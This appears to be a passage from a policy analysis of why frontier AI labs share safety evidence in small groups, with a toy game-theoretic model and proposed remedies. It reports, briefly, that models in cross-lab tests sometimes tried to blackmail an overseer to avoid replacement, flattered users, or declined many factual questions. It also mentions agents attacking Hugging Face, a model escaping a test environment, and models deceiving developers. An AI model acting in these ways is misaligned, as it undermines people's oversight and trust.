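The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which Anthropic and OpenAI helped to found, had 305 members by October 2026, including the Chinese company Ant Group. It works on open standards that let AI agents from different companies operate together. Despite its size, it isn't a club in Pin's sense, because its members don't have to reveal what is wrong with their models.

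No second club is visible, possibly because the outsiders share informally or are too different to learn from each other. xAI, Cohere and DeepSeek have different governments, customers and kinds of model, and links between them might take far more effort than links between companies a few miles apart in California. The outsiders may also get much of what they need by reading about defences that other developers already use.

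The remaining possibility is that knowledge isn't what brings labs together in the first place.

### What else could explain the groups

**Capability** is the most serious rival explanation, because the Forum writes it into its rules and because it is hard to separate from safety knowledge. Labs with the strongest models tend to find new dangers first, so a group sorted by capability will look sorted by safety knowledge even if no member considered what the others know.

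The two explanations differ over organisations that know a lot about safety but train no frontier models. FAR.AI, the evaluator METR and government testing institutes all have evidence that a safety team would want. A club that chose members only for their knowledge would invite them. The Forum doesn't, because its members must develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. According to 李, the planners of the Authority considered Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, as a scientific adviser. So the labs do seem to value such expertise, but in a different role.

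Meta provides a partial test. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Meta's models caught up with the leaders by October while Zuckerberg still opposed a coordinated slowdown. Capability alone therefore doesn't bring a lab into every group. A better test will come if the Authority launches. If its first evaluations cover the Muse models, the Authority is choosing which models to test by their capability, but Meta would still decide whether to become a member.

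**Nationality** explains the absence of Chinese labs better than safety knowledge does. All the companies in the three groups are American, and Cohere and the French developer Mistral are missing too. An American lab might also break export-control law by sending a Chinese company details of how a model helps with weapons. But nationality can't explain why xAI is outside the Forum or why Amazon and Microsoft aren't among the Authority's founders. It seems to rule out foreign labs first, and some other factor then decides among the American ones. Nationality also seems to matter less when the information is less sensitive, since a Chinese company could join a foundation for agent standards.

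**Legal exposure** could discourage labs from sharing safety information, though nothing suggests that Meta has left the Forum's sharing agreement. Meta joined well before August, when it agreed to pay some $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it misled consumers about harm to children and teenagers. That experience might make a company reluctant to describe its models' flaws in writing to five competitors. CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026), published after the settlement, reports Zuckerberg's view that competition and liability give companies enough reason to act individually.

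The antitrust suit over the alleged slowdown pact explains even less. The plaintiffs filed it three days after Zuckerberg's post, and they sued Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but not Meta. Those three labs were still planning the Authority a week later.

**Politics** explains the Joint Commitment best. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the companies signed it on the day President Trump hosted their representatives at the White House. The list of signatories may therefore reflect the administration's guest list more than the companies' choice of partners. It includes Nvidia, which is best known for selling chips to the others and whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

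Politics also affected who founded the Authority. In 李's account, the draft executive order stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly objected, and the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went further. On this account, the three became founders partly because they were the companies already asking Washington for a regulator.

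Business ties may also matter. Google and Amazon have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Companies that already share contracts, lawyers and secure channels can start exchanging safety evidence with less effort. These ties might explain why Amazon and Microsoft have less need of a smaller group, since each may learn a good deal from the lab it has invested in.

The membership lists roughly fit a sequence in which labs are considered based on nationality, qualify based on capability, and sign up for a particular project based on politics. Safety knowledge could also influence each step, but the lists would look much the same if it had no influence. The small group of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is the best evidence for Pin's account, but it is also the case where capability and safety knowledge are hardest to tell apart.

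### When two labs deal with each other directly

Exchanges between two labs show more about how labs choose partners than a large group does, because each lab has to choose the other. In the best-documented example, from the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published their results together in August, both under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

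| | Anthropic testing OpenAI's models | OpenAI testing Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Better results | o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in most tests | The models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones |
| Worse results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much readier to help with simulated misuse, including work on biological weapons | The models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini |

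Anthropic also found that every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In simulations that gave the models a strong motive and an easy opportunity, models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail the person in charge to avoid being replaced. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one set of factual tests. As a result, they made fewer false statements than o3 and o4-mini, which answered more often.

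Pin would predict this choice of partners, since the two labs are at the top of both sets of ratings. But the exchange differed from his model in other ways. Each lab examined the other's models directly, so neither had to trust the other's claims about them. Both also published their findings, which gave outsiders most of the benefit without having to join.

The exchange covered only released models, which any competitor could already study, so neither lab had to reveal what its next model could do. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, as *Wired* reported, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. So at least these two labs could keep cooperating on safety during a commercial dispute.

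In December 2026 the two labs made a joint statement on cryptography, but only after telling the US government. The statement resulted from a different kind of exchange, in which the labs must have shared at least enough information to learn that they had made similar discoveries and to agree on what to disclose.

This was again the top-rated pair, but capability explains the pairing just as well, because a lab can share a discovery like this only if its models are strong enough to make it. The discovery also suggests that the two labs' evidence overlaps. If both had found the same weaknesses, they could have learned little from each other beyond confirmation. Labs that sort themselves by capability may often have partners who are very well informed but mostly know the same things they do.

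The two labs published their test results in 2025 but are withholding their cryptographic methods. Only two labs and a few government agencies seem to have access to the full evidence on the cryptographic weaknesses, a smaller group than any in the table of members.

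## Rules that could widen the sharing

Labs may keep a newcomer out of their sharing group because it knows too little to be worth another link, because it may leak what it learns, or because it is a competitor they would rather not help. Each proposed remedy addresses only some of these reasons, and a badly designed one could make the sharing narrower.

### Paying the best-informed labs

In the four-lab example, mixed pairs break up because the well-informed labs lose by joining them and nobody compensates those labs for the loss. Pin's stability test leaves out such payments, and he doesn't work out what they would change, so the figures here are not his.

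At a link cost of 0.05, moving from sorted to mixed pairs lowers each well-informed lab's payoff by 0.056 and raises each less-informed lab's payoff by 0.167. Suppose each less-informed lab pays its partner an amount p. Labs that leave together can now pay each other too, so a group will leave if its members' total payoff would be higher on their own than if they stayed.

| Labs that might leave together | Best total on their own | Total if they stay | They stay if |
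|---|---|---|---|
| One well-informed lab | −0.200 | −0.217 + p | p is at least 0.017 |
| Both well-informed labs | −0.322 | −0.433 + 2p | p is at least 0.056 |
| Both well-informed labs and one other | −0.600 | −0.650 + p | p is at least 0.050 |
| One less-informed lab | −0.500 | −0.217 − p | p is at most 0.283 |
| Both less-informed labs | −0.767 | −0.433 − 2p | p is at most 0.167 |
| One well-informed lab and both others | −0.729 | −0.650 − p | p is at most 0.079 |

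Any payment between 0.056 and 0.079 keeps the labs in mixed pairs. If the payment is lower, the two well-informed labs pair up with each other. If it is higher, the two less-informed labs do better by sharing one well-informed partner and splitting the payment, which leaves the other well-informed lab alone. No other regrouping helps, because one lab of each kind gets −0.433 in total whether the two stay or leave, and all four labs together can't do better than mixed pairs.

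This check covers only closed groups, where Pin's argument for honesty holds. If labs could also trust reports outside such groups, one well-informed lab could share information with both of the others over separate links, which might undercut the mixed pairs.

A wider range of payments would work when links take fewer resources. At a link cost of 0.02, the best arrangement is one club of all four labs, and any payment between 0.033 and 0.096 from each less-informed lab to a well-informed one would hold it together.

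Payments can stop working when labs are rivals. Suppose again that a lab gains r for every unit of a competitor's squared error. At a link cost of 0.05, no payment works once r is above about 0.05. The two well-informed labs could then do better by admitting only one of the less-informed labs and leaving the other alone with its large error, and the less-informed labs aren't willing to pay enough to prevent this.

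The payment need not be large. The minimum of 0.056 is slightly more than a lab spends on one link. Money is the simplest form, but a small developer may have little of it, and lawyers would question payments between competitors. A less-informed lab could instead lend engineers to run its partner's safety tests. This would give both labs more evidence, though the engineers would see much of the partner's work. A company with many data centres but few safety findings might offer computing power.

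Labs, like any buyer of evidence, can't judge a jailbreak before seeing it and have little reason to pay for it afterward. A yearly fee avoids this problem, but the seller can collect the fee and send very little. Paying per report would reward quantity.

Several labs pay outside researchers for jailbreaks through bug bounties, but no lab is publicly known to pay another lab for safety evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's members pay fees, which fund the Forum and don't go to whichever member contributes most.

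### A trusted hub

A hub collects reports from every lab and sends each lab a summary of them all. Its main advantage is that each lab needs only one link, however many labs take part.

In the four-lab example, suppose each lab's link to the hub lowers its payoff by 0.05 and gives it everything the four know. Its squared error falls to 0.091 and its payoff is −0.141. A well-informed lab gets −0.161 in its closed pair, so it would now gain 0.020 by letting the others in.

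However, someone has to pay for the hub. If it also spends 0.05 on each of the four links, the total is 0.2. If the labs split this equally, each would pay 0.05, and the well-informed labs would prefer to go back to their pair. But the less-informed labs each gain 0.242 compared with their own pair, so they could pay the full 0.2 between them and still be much better off.

Pin's argument that members of a clique would report truthfully also applies to a hub, if the hub sends every lab the same summary and the labs all want to act alike. A lab that misreports can correct the summary for its own lie, but the others can't. It then has to choose between acting on the distorted summary and acting differently from the other labs.

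A hub solves the problem of burdensome links, but the argument for it fails once labs gain enough from each other's mistakes. With γ at 1 and r above 1/6, a lab in a group of four does better to withhold its evidence, even with a hub. The well-informed labs would refuse to join at any r above 0.04. They would rather keep their pair, because the hub helps their competitors so much more than it helps them.

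A hub that returns only summaries also changes the risk of leaks. Four labs sending their evidence to the hub create four copies, compared with twelve in a club where each lab shares with every other. But the hub holds all four copies, so one break-in could expose them all.

The Forum is partly a hub that turns what its six members share into guidance and test datasets. But its staff have no laboratory where they could check whether a member is leaving something out.

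A government institute that tests models itself depends less on what labs choose to report. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests advanced models, tells developers about the weaknesses it finds and shares "best practice mitigations against a specific risk". *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

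But Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute can't legally compel labs to give it access to their models and relies on their goodwill. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. If the two labs with the highest safety ratings stay away, the hub loses the evidence that the other labs most need. In the four-lab example, the well-informed pair supplies 8 of the 10 units of precision.

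In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee drew a similar conclusion about the UK. It wrote that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor the disclosure of incidents, and it listed the lack of legal powers over model access as one of ten gaps. Such powers would work only on companies within the UK's reach, and most of the leading developers are in the United States or China.

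Government institutes also share with each other. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announces the first joint guidance from a ten-member network that includes the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The guidance covers how to test models. A poorly informed lab can use it to improve its tests, but won't learn from it what others have found.

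Cybersecurity hubs have had trouble both collecting information and controlling who receives it. The US government's automated exchange lost most of its volume when one large contributor left. Earlier, a security firm had broken with CERT, claiming that the centre passed reports to competitors. A lab will probably want a say in who receives its evidence, but if every contributor can veto any recipient, the hub becomes another closed club.

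*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes a scheme that would take that choice away from the hub. Developers would send safety-critical information to both government and other developers, and independent experts would receive the key parts. Outside labs would get evidence faster, but competitors would also learn more than they would from a summary.

### A second tier of members

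The requirements for full membership of a sharing group may be too demanding for a newcomer, and full members have access to everything the group shares. A second tier of members could receive some of the evidence on easier terms.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum announced that it would pilot voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, "starting with other frontier AI companies". It also planned to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish. In its May issue brief, the Forum was still working to include other frontier companies and exploring what it could share with governments. By early December no result was public, so it is unclear whether any outside lab has received anything.

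A second tier could do a lot of good with a limited share of the evidence, because a poorly informed lab benefits most from the first evidence it receives. In the four-lab example, the less-informed pair has a squared error of 0.333. Receiving all of the well-informed pair's evidence would reduce that error to 0.091. Receiving a quarter of the evidence, measured by its precision, would reduce it to 0.2, achieving 55% of the full improvement.

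The members could therefore keep their most dangerous files to themselves. They might sensibly share warnings, test methods and fixes with the second tier, but withhold working attacks and the abilities of unreleased models. This deals with the fear of leaks and with part of the burden of links. It would appeal to the members because they decide what to share.

For the same reason, the second tier could get very little useful information. Members that compete with the newcomers could send them only old jailbreaks, and the Forum could still report that it had widened the sharing. For outsiders to judge whether the newcomers benefit, the Forum would have to publish how long a typical finding takes to reach the second tier and how many of the newcomers' models were still vulnerable when it arrived.

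Tiers also make honesty harder. A lab in the outer tier that reports to the inner one but sees only part of what the inner labs know may have reason to exaggerate, much like the agents at the ends of Pin's line. The Forum could avoid this by not asking outer labs for information, but then the inner members would learn nothing from them and would need some other reason to take part, such as the risk that an accident at an outer lab would harm them too.

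### Laws that require incident reports

A law can make a lab disclose what it would otherwise keep quiet out of rivalry or embarrassment. But when a lab reports an incident to a government, other labs don't automatically learn about it.

In its issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum separates three activities that people often confuse. *Information sharing* is continuous, two-way and usually voluntary, and is meant to prevent harm. *Incident reporting* means formally notifying an authority after a particular event, usually because a law requires it. *Incident response* means containing the damage while an incident is under way. The Forum handles only voluntary sharing, and it said in slides for a government workshop that month that it has no part in mandatory reporting.

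California and the EU both have reporting rules for frontier developers. California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents". According to the National Law Review, these include unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls.

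According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must report the chain of events in a serious incident, the model's part in it, the harm, the root cause and what they have done to correct the fault.

| | California (SB 53) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| First report due | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
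| Follow-up | A yearly report by the state on all incidents | Updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Who receives the developer's report | California's Office of Emergency Services | The relevant EU authorities |
| What other labs receive | The yearly report, without names | Nothing as a matter of routine |

In California, other labs will usually not see the original reports. The statute, in Counsel Stack's copy, exempts the reports from the state's public-records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. The state's summary will combine the incidents and leave out names, and as CalMatters (2025) pointed out, it won't show readers which models pose the threat. The first summary is due to the legislature on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and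 Professions Code*.

A lab could learn from such a summary that models sometimes deceive their developers, but not how to detect the deception in its own model, and it might have to wait nearly a year for the summary. Leaving out names also does little to protect a company when the incident is well known, since there are so few frontier developers.

California's law, by contrast, is meant to give policymakers evidence about risks, according to Singer and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*. They report that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and they think the state needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what will happen once the state has a company's report.

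The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed how much these rules can miss. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, says California officials thought the incident fell below the threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to share lessons with the rest of the industry.

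GovAI wants governments to extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of serious cases and a rule that the lessons reach other developers. Of the remedies here, that last rule comes closest to giving an outside lab evidence without the lab having to ask a club's members for it. Developers bound by the rule could still describe an incident so narrowly that the lesson was of little use, though an independent investigator would make this harder.

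The Forum, however, argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better, because broad reporting duties produce too many reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. It also warns that companies will hold back in a sharing group if what they say there can trigger a duty to report.

This worry is reasonable, and the four-lab example gives it some support. If any shared finding might lead to an investigation, the link cost rises, and the well-informed labs stop sharing with each other once it passes 0.089. But the Forum is defending a channel that only its members are known to use. A lab outside the Forum would not receive reports of near misses through that channel or under a law. The Forum's case for keeping these reports voluntary would be much stronger if outside labs could join the channel.

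A *safe harbour* could reduce the conflict. Under GovAI's proposal, governments would test arrangements that reward companies for reporting early and candidly, for example by not using the report to punish them. A company could report a reckless act to escape the penalty for it, so the protection would need limits. The Forum also dislikes deadlines that assume a company already knows the cause. The EU's staged reports seem a good answer to that objection, because the first notice can be short and the explanation can follow.

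### Shared technical practice

A lab can often improve its safety by copying a better-informed lab's practices, without learning what that lab has found. For instance, it could copy a procedure for keeping an agent inside its test environment without knowing which model once escaped.

The AI Security Institute plans to help develop practices of this kind. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, follows a commitment the UK's prime minister made at the United Nations three weeks earlier. According to the institute, AI's abilities have outpaced several of the practices labs use to manage risk, and some risks now appear while a model is still in development. The institute intends to describe the controls labs most urgently need and to work on them with developers and others. The results might later inform formal technical standards, but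 the institute says it isn't trying to impose requirements.

Labs would probably accept this more readily than the other remedies. A description of a good test reveals little about the model, is much less useful to attackers than a jailbreak, and can go to any number of readers. Better methods may also help even when labs are racing each other. In the modified version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cancelled out the benefit of a ready-made fix by moving faster, but they kept the benefit of evidence that made caution more effective.

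However, knowing the right procedure doesn't make a lab follow it. A voluntary practice will be most useful to labs that want to be careful but don't know how, and will do little about a competitor that finds the controls too slow. Sharing a method also gives other labs less than sharing the findings would. If the best-informed lab knows that a certain kind of training leads to deception, labs that have only a general procedure for finding deception may need months to learn the same thing.

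The institute also needs the best-informed labs to tell it which controls work. If they keep their newest models from its testers, it will be writing about practices for systems it hasn't examined.

### Agreements that labs can't easily leave

Pin acknowledges that if agents could leave only alone or in pairs, more groupings would be stable and some might be more efficient. His point is about how economists define stability, but it could also give labs a reason to write a contract, because a contract can change which departures are possible.

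In the club of all four labs, at a link cost of 0.02, each well-informed lab gets −0.151. It would get −0.200 alone and −0.131 in a pair with the other well-informed lab. So neither would leave on its own, and the club fails only because they can leave together. If the members agreed that any lab may leave but may not then join another sharing group for two years, neither well-informed lab could gain by leaving, at least during those two years.

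This works only while the link cost is below about 0.036. Above that, a well-informed lab would rather be alone than in a club of all four, so the other members would have to pay it to stay, or the club would have to connect through a hub instead of linking every lab to every other.

A leading lab might sign such an agreement if it isn't sure of staying ahead. At a link cost of 0.02, a leader does 0.020 worse in the inclusive club than in sorted pairs. But if sorted pairs form and it has dropped into the less-informed pair, it loses 0.222. The inclusive club is therefore the better choice for any leader that sees more than a 9% chance of falling behind for the length of the agreement. Meta's rise to the frontier in 2026 suggests that a lab's rank can change quickly, although a lead in capability isn't the same as a lead in safety knowledge. A lab that expects to stay ahead permanently has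 no such reason to sign.

The existing groups bind their members rather loosely. The Forum asks for three years of funding and participation, but its sharing agreement is voluntary. The planned Standards Authority could become stricter, since, according to Stan, the labs behind it are modeling it on FINRA. US law requires most brokerages that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. Without a similar law, a lab such as Meta can decline to join the Authority.

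An agreement can keep a lab in the club without making it share anything useful. A member that can't leave may send empty reports, and Pin finds that such babbling is possible in every network. The agreement would therefore have to require members to do things their partners can check, such as running an agreed set of tests and reporting the results by a fixed date.

A ban on smaller groups could also do harm. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, it was sensible for them to talk to each other and to the government first. A milder rule would let a few members share a finding among themselves, as long as they told the rest once somebody had fixed the problem or a set time had passed. The Forum already suggests a time limit like this, such as twelve months, for weaknesses found in its members' biological tests.
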